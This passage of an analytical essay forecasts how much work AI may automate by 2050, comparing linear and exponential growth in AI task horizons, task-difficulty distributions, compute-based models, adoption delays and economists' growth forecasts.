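- On the exponential path, it doubles every seven months, which was METR's original estimate.
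- On the S-shaped path, it starts out growing at almost the same rate but levels off at 1,000 hours.
- On the step-like path, it stays flat apart from tenfold jumps in 2036, 2046 and 2056.

On the linear path, reaching 160 hours takes (160 − 16)/14, or 10.3 years. On the exponential path, it takes 3.3 doublings, or 1.9 years.

| Path | A month's work | A year's work | Ten years' work | Horizon in mid-2050 |
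|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2036 (10.3 years) | 2168 (142 years) | 3453 (1,427 years) | 352 hours |
| Exponential | 2028 (1.9 years) | 2030 (4.1 years) | 2032 (6.0 years) | 39 trillion hours |
| S-shaped | 2028 (2.1 years) | Never | Never | 1,000 hours |
| Step-like | 2036 | 2056 | After 2056 | 1,600 hours |

Only the exponential path reaches the year-long task by 2050. The S-shaped path reaches the month-long task less than two months after the exponential path, so the date of that milestone would hardly help to tell the two apart. The linear and step-like paths both reach the month-long task in 2036 but reach the year-long task 112 years apart.

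The exponential path's figure for 2050, 39 trillion hours, has no practical meaning. It is more than five years of work by everyone in the world's labour force, and nobody has a single task of that size. The path is useful only up to the length of the longest task people do.

Only a large error in the exponential dates would change the answer for 2050. Even if each doubling took 28 months, four times as long as assumed, the horizon would still reach 20,000 hours by mid-2050. On the linear path, the horizon would have to grow by 83 hours a year, about six times the assumed gain, to reach the year-long task by mid-2050. On the S-shaped path, the ceiling matters more than the pace. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 hours to 3,000 would bring the year-long task within reach in 2031.

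A 50% success rate is too low for most paid work. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example with β equal to 1, an AI needs a 50% horizon of 640 hours to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time. Requiring 80% success delays the date by 14 months under exponential growth, to 2029, and by 34 years under linear growth, to 2071.

Later models are already ahead of the linear path. Faisal's article put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a 40-hour work week in autumn 2026. The linear path doesn't reach 40 hours until early 2028, and the exponential path reaches it in spring 2027. If the horizon doubled every four months, close to the recent pace, AI would reach the three targets in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

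### From horizons to shares of tasks

Automation forecasts usually give a share of tasks, so the forecaster also needs to know how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty. One simple assumption is that thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many tasks take between one and two hours as take between 100 and 200 hours.

Suppose that software tasks are spread in this way from one minute to 20,000 hours, and that the horizon must equal a task's length for AI to take it over. The share of tasks within reach at a horizon of h hours is then

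share = ln(60h) / ln(1,200,000),

because h hours is 60h minutes and 20,000 hours is 1.2 million minutes. The whole range contains about 20 doublings, so each one adds about 5 percentage points. A horizon of 16 hours is almost ten doublings above one minute, which puts 49% of tasks within reach at the start.

| Mid-year | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped | Step-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
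| 2028 | 56% | 66% | 65% | 49% |
| 2030 | 60% | 83% | 76% | 49% |
| 2032 | 62% | 100% | 78% | 49% |
| 2040 | 68% | 100% | 79% | 66% |
| 2050 | 71% | 100% | 79% | 82% |

The exponential path adds 8.5 percentage points to the share of tasks automated every year until it finishes in 2032, so exponential growth in capability produces linear growth in that share. On the linear path, growth in the share slows from 4.5 points in the first year to 0.3 in the last.

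The share of tasks newly automated each year equals the share of tasks in each doubling of difficulty multiplied by the number of doublings that year. The exponential path has 1.7 doublings every year. The linear path has 0.9 in the first year and 0.06 in the last, because the 14 hours added each year are a large increase on 16 hours but a small one on 338.

Large differences in capability also produce much smaller differences in the share of tasks automated. In 2050, the exponential horizon is about a hundred billion times as long as the linear one, but the shares are 100% and 71% respectively. A forecaster who wrongly assumed linear growth would be far off on the hardest tasks but right about most tasks, because AI reaches most of them early on either path.

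The starting figure of 49% depends on the shortest task on the list taking a minute. If it took an hour instead, machines could do only 28% of the tasks at the start and 59% by 2050 on the linear path. Dividing work into shorter tasks therefore raises the estimate of how much machines can already do.

### Counting tasks or counting hours

The share of tasks within reach can also differ greatly from the share of working time they take up. One ten-year task takes as long as 1.2 million one-minute tasks. If the even spread describes the number of tasks, a 16-hour horizon covers 49% of tasks but only 0.08% of working time.

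When automation is measured in hours, the linear path now produces a straight line instead of the exponential path. It rises by only 0.07 percentage points a year and reaches 1.8% of hours in 2050. The exponential path reaches 10% of hours in mid-2030, half in late 2031 and all of them seven months later. On the exponential path, machines would first take over many small tasks with little effect on the working day, then take over most of the remaining work in about two years.

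Real jobs are less extreme, but the two measures still differ. Public datasets do not record how long each instance of a task takes, so Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimated the time that US workers spend on nearly 18,000 tasks. They combined official data on how often workers do each task with a language model's judgements of which tasks take longer. The resulting rankings matched those of workers in five occupations about as well as a typical worker's ranking matched the group's.

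Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then looked at tasks on which language models could save substantial time. For massage therapists, these made up 44% of tasks but only 16% of working hours, because they were mostly tasks like record-keeping. For actuaries, they made up 37% of tasks but 89% of hours. Of the 25 occupations most exposed to AI by the usual count of tasks, 11 dropped off the list when the researchers counted hours instead. So even if a forecast that half of tasks will be automated by 2050 is right, the share of working hours automated could vary widely between jobs.

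### Hanson's argument from a steady pace

The case for an evenly spread logarithmic scale comes mainly from Robin Hanson, whose lognormal version appeared earlier. He argued for it more directly in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), a review of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*. Ford had warned that falling computer prices could displace many workers at once if many jobs needed about the same computing power. Hanson replied that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had stayed fairly steady. He inferred that jobs differ greatly in the computing power they need and are spread rather evenly along that scale, with no sign of a large group about to be automated together.

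If the price of computing halved every two years, it fell by a factor of about 34 billion over those 70 years. For computers to have taken over jobs at a steady rate throughout, the computing power those jobs required must have ranged over more than ten orders of magnitude.

Ford's evidence for a clump included Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson fairly objected that the figure rested mainly on subjective labels, which marked 30 kinds of job as automatable and 40 as not, with almost no explanation. But his own premise is also weak, because he had no measured series of displacement rates, and he said in the same review that he would like to see one.

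Steady displacement, if it really occurred, has another possible explanation. *Automation As Colonization Wave*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes an analysis of how much US jobs had been automated over twenty years. The job features that predicted automation hardly changed, and the best predictor was how far the speed of equipment set the pace of the job. But jobs became more suitable for automation, by about a third of a standard deviation. The post suggests that automating one task makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate because it leaves them with more standard inputs and a more controlled setting, much as settlers clear land next to existing farms.

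If that explanation is right, displacement could be steady because automation spreads slowly from task to task, however difficulty is distributed. Thresholds would also fall as machines took over nearby tasks. The worked example keeps every threshold fixed, so its dates would be too late for tasks near automated ones.

### A model with a continuum of jobs

Fourteen years before the review, Hanson had published a model that shows how the spread of jobs sets the length of the transition. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, imagines a continuous range of job types, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do every job up to a border, b, and people do the rest. If a(b) is people's advantage at the border, M the amount of computer labour and H the amount of human labour, then

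M/H = a(b) × b/(1 − b).

The equation follows from spreading computers evenly over their jobs and people evenly over theirs. At the border job, computers and people must then contribute the same amount, so M/b equals a(b) × H/(1 − b).

In Hanson's numerical example, people's advantage over computers, a(b), is three times as large at the 75th percentile job as at the 25th. As computers' share of jobs, b, rises from 25% to 75%, b/(1 − b) rises ninefold, from 1/3 to 3. With the threefold rise in a(b), computer labour per person must therefore grow 27-fold. He calculates that this takes four years if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year. Over those four years, computers' share of jobs triples, and so does spending on them relative to output. Prices fall fourfold and output per person rises about 2.2-fold, so computer labour per person grows by 3 × 4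 × 2.2, or roughly 27-fold.

The threefold gap is an illustrative assumption. A wider gap makes the transition much longer under the same equations. The table uses a more ordinary growth rate for output per person of 3% a year.

| People's advantage at the 75th percentile job, relative to the 25th | Time for computers to go from 25% to 75% of jobs |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 years |
| 1,000 times | 21 years |
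| 1,000,000 times | 40 years |

Each further factor of ten in the gap adds about six years. In the model, exponential progress in computing can therefore produce either Ford's sudden wave or Hanson's steady pace. If computers had 25% of jobs in 2026, the model would predict that they have 75% by 2050 with a thousandfold gap, but not with a millionfold one.

### Thick tails and upper limits

When automation finishes, if it ever does, depends on the hardest tasks. Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to perform it. They assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially, then compare different distributions of complexity across tasks.

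In the business-as-usual scenario, task difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, whose thick tail means there are always harder tasks left to automate. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The simulation starts with 61% of tasks automated and automates 1% of the rest each year, so machines do about 69% of tasks after 24 years. The yearly gain starts at 0.4 percentage points and slowly shrinks.

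Korinek and Suh set an upper limit on task complexity in their scenarios of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They reason that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so the tasks it can perform must be finite too. They spread tasks evenly up to that limit on a logarithmic scale, as in the software example, so the automated share again rises in a straight line, by about 2 percentage points a year if full automation takes 20 years and about 8 if it takes five.

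Those two durations are inputs to the model. Korinek and Suh took them from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. They then set the upper limit on complexity to match. The scenarios show what would follow from his estimate but provide no evidence for it.

A fourth scenario mixes the two distributions. Machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years, but people keep doing a long tail of other tasks indefinitely, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. A forecaster who watched only the first few years might wrongly expect automation to finish soon.

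Assuming a Pareto tail and exponential growth does not determine the pace of automation either. Tadepalli makes the same two assumptions about AI research. With his central estimates, the time horizon doubles every 131 days and machines take over about 92% of the remaining research work each year, compared with 1% of remaining tasks in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. Part of the difference is that Korinek and Suh chose a pace consistent with a century of economic growth, while Tadepalli used recent measurements from one field. Both paths would still look like straight lines on a chart with a logarithmic axis for the share of work left to people.

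### From computing power to automation in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another, starts from effective compute instead of task length. The automatable share stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches a first threshold, C₁. It then rises evenly with the logarithm of effective compute, C, until it reaches 100% at a second threshold, T. Between the two,

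share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (ln C − ln C₁) / (ln T − ln C₁),

where f₀ is the initial share.

By default, the share of tasks automated starts at 10% (f₀), and the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations. The share begins to rise at about 10^30.5 operations and reaches 100% at about 10^36.5. Each of the six tenfold increases between those thresholds adds 15 percentage points.

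*GATE* calculates future compute from investment decisions and allows extra computing power at run time to make up for smaller training runs. The calculation here leaves out both and assumes a fixed growth rate, to show what the map from compute to automation implies by itself. If the effective compute of the largest training run grew tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimated for AI as a whole, the automatable share of tasks would stay at 10% until late 2029, then rise by 15 percentage points a year to 100% in late 2035. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, the share would rise from 10% in 2034 to 100% in 2046.

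Suppose instead that compute grows linearly, with the largest run growing tenfold in 2025 and then gaining the same number of operations every year. It would take about 7,000 years to reach even the first threshold.

The default values are uncertain enough to move the end date past 2050 even if the growth shape stays the same. Epoch AI puts the requirement for full automation between 10^33 and 10^41 operations. With a tenfold increase every two years, the lower limit implies full automation in 2039 and the upper limit in 2055. The default requirement comes from an earlier estimate based partly on the computation done by the human brain and by evolution.

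The gap between the first and second thresholds is even less well supported. Epoch AI says it has "only weak evidence" for this parameter and inferred a plausible value from studies of what AI can already automate and predictions of substantial automation within a decade. It chose the straight line on a logarithmic scale for simplicity, and says the framework could use any other mapping.

The initial shares also show how loosely these models define a task. *GATE* starts with 10% of tasks automated, partly because that figure fits the small share of world output spent on computing. Korinek and Suh start at 61%, so that workers receive about two-thirds of income in their model. Both figures describe much the same economy, so a forecast of "70% automated by 2050" would mean a large change in *GATE* and a small one in Korinek and Suh's model.

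### Evidence on how difficulty is spread

Nobody has measured the thresholds of a representative sample of tasks. The closest substitute is data on how long tasks take people, and Tadepalli compares three such datasets.

| Dataset | Tasks | Median length | Three-quarters are no longer than | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks with timed human attempts | 96 | 0.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 18.5 hours |
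| Real issues from open-source software projects | 246 | 1.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 10 hours |
| GDPval, work tasks from 44 occupations | 1,320 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 605 hours |

None of these datasets is a neutral sample of work. METR chose its tasks to test AI. For the second dataset, researchers asked developers to submit issues that would take no more than two hours. Experts reported the GDPval times themselves, and other professionals reviewed them.

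The data are sparsest for the longest tasks, which matter most for 2050. Tadepalli's central estimate of the tail comes from the 15 METR tasks longer than four hours. He weights each task by its length, so these account for 74% of the total hours. Starting the tail at one hour adds 12 tasks and lowers his estimate of k, which measures how quickly long tasks become rarer, from 1.31 to 0.52. The longest task in the sample takes 18.5 hours, barely above the starting horizon in the worked example, and the four growth paths diverge almost entirely beyond that length.

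Outside software, task lengths seem to cluster on a logarithmic scale. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, workers reported lengths from under a minute to over a week, but most tasks took between 1 and 10 hours. If AI could do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, a horizon that doubled every seven months would grow from 1 to 10 hours in under two years, causing the kind of rush of automation that Ford feared.

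The same study gives reason to doubt that this would happen, because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that length barely separates the tasks AI can complete from those it can't. The average failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years across tasks from five minutes to 24 hours long. For text-based work of this kind, a forecaster can directly measure the share of tasks that AI completes, without first estimating a horizon and a distribution of task lengths.

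Some longer tasks are easier to hand over to AI than very short ones. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used AI models to rate whether an AI agent could fully take over each of 18,796 tasks. Tasks that take a person about 12 minutes were the most likely to be rated as fully delegable. On the fitted curve, the odds are about a third as high for a one-minute task and a twelfth as high for an eight-hour one. Many very short tasks, such as checking a patient's reaction, are part of a physical or social activity, so an agent can't do them separately. The AI models also estimated the task lengths, so the curve may partly reflect their assumptions.

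These results limit how far the software example applies to other work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) notes that a time horizon depends on the set of tasks and on the skill and background knowledge of the people who did them. So a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean AI can do 16-hour tasks in accounting or nursing.

Alpay and colleagues assume that task difficulty follows a Beta(2,5) distribution, a lopsided bell curve with most tasks towards the easy end. They say this reflects the mix of tasks in most jobs, but cite no measurements. If their linear trend continued to 2050, machines would do 71% of tasks. If tasks were instead spread evenly over their difficulty scale, the same trend would give 36%.

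The software example is just as sensitive. The next table shows how much of the work beyond AI's reach in mid-2026, measured in hours, would still be out of reach in mid-2050. The first column of results assumes that working hours are spread evenly across task lengths on a logarithmic scale, up to 20,000-hour tasks. The other two use Tadepalli's central and lowest estimates of the tail, extended far beyond the tasks he fitted.

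| Path | Even spread | Pareto tail, k = 1.31 | Pareto tail, k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 57% | 2% | 20% |
| S-shaped | 42% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Step-like | 35% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Exponential | 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With exponential growth, the spread makes almost no difference by 2050, although it changes how quickly the work disappears before then. With linear growth, even a forecaster who knew that the horizon would gain exactly 14 hours a year could still expect people to keep anywhere from 2% to 57% of that work, depending on the spread.

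## How much of automation by 2050 depends on things other than capability?

Employers often have good reasons to keep a person on a task that could technically be automated. By 2050, those reasons could matter as much as the shape of capability growth.

### Why an automatable task can stay with a person

METR gives three reasons why an AI with an 8-hour time horizon could not take over every job. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge, horizons vary greatly between fields, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

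Some work also needs far higher reliability than 50% or 80%. With the same success curve as before (β equal to 1), a 16-hour horizon at 50% reliability corresponds to about 10 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to look much like the trend at 50%.

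To do an 8-hour task with 99% reliability, an AI on this curve needs a 50% horizon of 792 hours. In the software example, the exponential path reaches that horizon in 2029 and the linear path reaches it in 2081.

People may keep doing a task because of cost, even when a machine could do it reliably. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the fixed cost of training or adapting a model for each task, which the simple automation condition leaves out. In the earlier invoice example, the clerk cost $3 per invoice and the faster system $1.50. If adapting the system costs $60,000, a firm has to process 40,000 invoices before it saves anything. A large retailer would switch and a small builder would keep the clerk, although both could buy the same AI.

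The benefit of automating one step can also depend on the steps around it. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a report but not the second. Someone has to read the AI's work, do the second step and return the report to the AI, which might take as long as writing the whole thing. Once AI can do the second step well enough, the firm gives it all three. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a theory of this effect, in which improving a step brings returns only after AI quality crosses a threshold. Steady progress in capability could then produce sudden jumps in adoption.

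Many firms would have to reorganise before they could hand over whole chains of tasks to AI. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) argues that most organisations still use AI to speed up workflows that predate it. The paper argues that this, more than any limit on what the models can do, is the main reason AI has not yet caused the disruption many people expect.

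The law reserves some tasks, such as signing a prescription, for people, and customers may want a person for others. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that people may go on valuing human performers in music, the arts and sport. He also recalls Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

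### What a delay does to the 2050 figures

Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an article by Jones.

The software example shows how much such a delay could matter. If firms hand over every task a fixed number of years after AI becomes able to do it, the share of tasks automated in 2050 will equal the share AI could do that many years earlier.

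| Delay | Automated by mid-2050, linear path | Automated by mid-2050, exponential path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 100% |
| 10 years | 68% | 100% |
| 20 years | 60% | 83% |
| 30 years | 0% | 0% |

With a 30-year delay, firms in 2050 would use only what AI could do in 2020. Counting back from 16 hours at METR's original pace puts AI's horizon in 2020 at under a minute, shorter than any task in the example. The shape of growth changes the result by 23 to 32 percentage points when the delay is 20 years or less, but has no effect when the delay is 30 years.

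A single delay for every task is unrealistic, since some programmers adopt a new model on the day it comes out. AI also runs on computers that most firms already own, whereas factories had to install wiring and motors to use electricity. A delay of 30 years therefore seems too long for software, but more plausible for work that needs new machines, buildings or laws.

### Why output could grow slowly anyway

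Even when firms automate some tasks, the effect on the economy depends on the tasks they have not automated. Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as complements, so more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. For example, a restaurant with an infinitely fast kitchen can still serve only as many people as its waiters can handle.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If σ is below one, and machines perform tasks that account for a share s of all costs with infinite productivity, output multiplies by

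(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table applies this formula with three values of σ.

| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour (a third of costs) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that the tasks a remote worker could do at a computer make up half of all labour. Even infinite productivity at those tasks would raise output by only 19% to 50% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is between 0.3 and 0.5.

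Their simulation of January 2026 adds growth over time. Automation raises output, part of that output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. The simulation starts in 2020 and rests on these main assumptions:

- The elasticity σ is 0.5.
- Machines' productivity at a task grows 5 percentage points a year faster than people's.
- People's own productivity at a task grows by 0.5% a year, a figure chosen "via introspection".
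- The list of tasks never changes, although people and machines can find new ways of doing them.

Growth speeds up slowly in the simulation. Output per person is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti tried three endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost the same for the first 75 years.

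### The ChatGPT estimates and the later versions

The speed of past automation is the weakest input. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry, then to estimate how far firms had automated each task in various years. The average for US private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In their published instructions for the car industry, they ask ChatGPT to consider how many farms had automated each task, apparently because the wording was left over from the instructions for agriculture. If automation happened at half the estimated speed, the minimum gap between machines' and people's productivity growth would fall from 6.1 percentage points a year to 1.2.

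In March, Jones and Tonetti revised the figures and added a second case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| Version | σ | Machines' yearly lead over people | Extra output by 2040 | Extra output by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 5.0 points | 4% | 19% |
| March, past patterns | 0.3 | 3.6 points | 3% | 13% |
| March, computer industry's pace | 0.3 | 9.5 points | 140% | Infinite |

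In the last row, income stays finite only if people must always perform some essential tasks. The newer runs in Jones's May slides give much the same result for past patterns, with output about 15% higher by 2060. They give somewhat faster growth in the other case.

The March version also has a short formula for whether growth eventually explodes. If x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks, growth explodes when

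Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

is above one. The 0.5% is people's own improvement and the 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. With x at 1.7%, as in the past-patterns case, Φ is just under one. With x at 4%, as in the computer case, it is about two. But if ChatGPT overestimated past automation by a factor of two, x would be 0.85% and Φ about 0.6. Growth in output per person would then settle at around 1.3% a year, lower than today's 2%. So the long-run result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured directly, although the small gain by 2040 is fairly stable across the versions that follow past patterns.

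Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that σ stops mattering once machines can do the remaining tasks too. The blog's author expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by around 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest run. The post also notes that Jones and Tonetti's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what recent AI can do.

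This objection is logically sound, since tasks that machines can do cheaply no longer hold anything back. The date is much more doubtful, because robots were still unreliable at many household tasks in late 2026. Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 for σ is also open to question. They based it partly on evidence of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, but other economists' estimates range from below one to above one, and above one there are no weak links.

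### What economists expect by 2050

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast AI progress and its economic effects separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

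On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI completes five-day coding tasks and manages complex business roles. They gave another 14% to a rapid scenario, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined 62%, compared with the economists' 61%.

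The same economists expected the economy to change much less, even in the rapid scenario. The table shows their forecasts for 2050.

| United States in 2050 | No scenario assumed | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| GDP | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Adults in the labour force | 58% | 55% |

The labour force figure was 62.6% in 2025. The economists attributed roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, about 10 million jobs, to AI. Their 80% interval for growth in that scenario was wide, from 1% to 7% a year. The top of that range is still below the growth of nearly 10% that Jones and Tonetti's March version reaches by 2040 at the computer industry's pace.

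In their written reasons, the economists mentioned the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some thought human labour would remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. If that is right, proving that capability grows linearly or exponentially would not resolve most of their disagreement about economic growth and jobs. Capability may still matter for forecasting which tasks are automated. The survey covered GDP and the labour force, and its scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so it provides little evidence about how far different paths of capability growth diverge after that.

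By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a reported time horizon of about a working week, so the coding part of the survey's moderate scenario for 2030 had arrived about four years early, at least at a 50% success rate. The economists' forecasts of capability now look cautious, but their forecasts for the economy have not yet had a comparable test.

### Three scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats the spread of AI as a separate input from its capability. In its model, AI takes over a task one instance at a time, so a law firm might review some contracts with AI and others without it. The amount of work AI does depends on how many tasks it can affect, how widely people use it for them, and whether it replaces the worker or only helps.

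As a hypothetical example, if AI can affect 80% of cognitive tasks, people use it for those tasks half the time, and half of those uses replace a worker, then AI has automated 20% of the work. Better models could raise the first figure to 100%, but that would increase the share of work automated only to 25%. If people instead used AI every time they did a task it can affect, the share would rise to 40%.

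The paper describes three scenarios and attaches no probabilities to them.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Other effects by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up by 0.1 points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment down by about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

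In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030. Wages in cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other work are 34% higher, because in the model people still do the physical work. That is also the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. Putting the median answers from a survey of 10,980 US adults into the same model gave results close to the substantial scenario.

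The extreme scenario adds more output in four years than the January simulation adds in forty, even though Jones helped to write both this paper and the simulations with Tonetti. Both use a σ of 0.5, so the difference comes largely from how much work AI is assumed to take over and how quickly. The three scenarios stay close together until the end of 2027, so the small labour market effects seen so far fit both the modest scenario and the start of the extreme one.

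### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Surveys of AI use give very different figures depending on what they count. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

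None of these figures measures automation. A business counts as a user if one employee asks a chatbot for help, and a daily user may still do every task the job involved before. The share of tasks AI has taken over must be well below the share of workers who use it.

AI has reached workers much faster than computers did, but it may be becoming part of their daily routine at about the same speed. Almost half of the US workforce used a computer keyboard at work by 1993, according to Quartz (2026). That was twelve years after IBM launched its personal computer, so if we ignore earlier machines, keyboard use grew by about 4 percentage points a year. Counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, daily use of AI at work has also grown by about 4 points a year, and occasional use by about 14. The comparison is rough, because some people used AI before ChatGPT and some of the keyboard users typed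 only occasionally.

If both trends continued in a straight line, every employee would be using AI occasionally by early 2030 and daily by 2046. Both will probably level off before they reach 100%, because AI is of little use in some jobs.

### Is adoption straighter than capability?

Jones and Tonetti's estimates for private business cover a longer period, though they have all their source's weaknesses. The next table compares them with two forecasts that someone could have made in 1975. One extends the rise since 1950 in a straight line. The other assumes that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking by the same proportion, about 1.6% a year.

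| Year | ChatGPT's estimate of tasks automated | Straight line | Constant proportion of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| 2023 | 81% | 97% | 79% |
| 2050 | – | 121% | 86% |

The straight-line forecast was only 5 percentage points too high after 25 years. After 48 years it was 16 points too high, and it predicted that every task would be automated by 2026. The share of tasks automated rose by fewer percentage points each year because fewer tasks remained, even though computing power grew exponentially for most of the period.

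On this evidence, a straight line describes adoption better than it describes capability measured in hours, for which a similar line failed within a year. A straight line for adoption should work for a decade or two in the middle of a technology's spread, when the share in use is not close to zero or its ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, capability has followed a straight line about as closely as adoption has, but each straight stretch has lasted only a few years.

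If the past pattern continues, the choice of curve makes little difference to the total share of tasks automated by 2050. Extending the line from 2000 to 2023 gives 92%, and letting the share not yet automated shrink by 1.7% a year gives 88%. If AI raises that rate to 4%, the pace in Jones and Tonetti's computer case, the total is 94%. The differences are larger as a share of the tasks that people still did in 2023, of which machines would take over between about a third and two-thirds.
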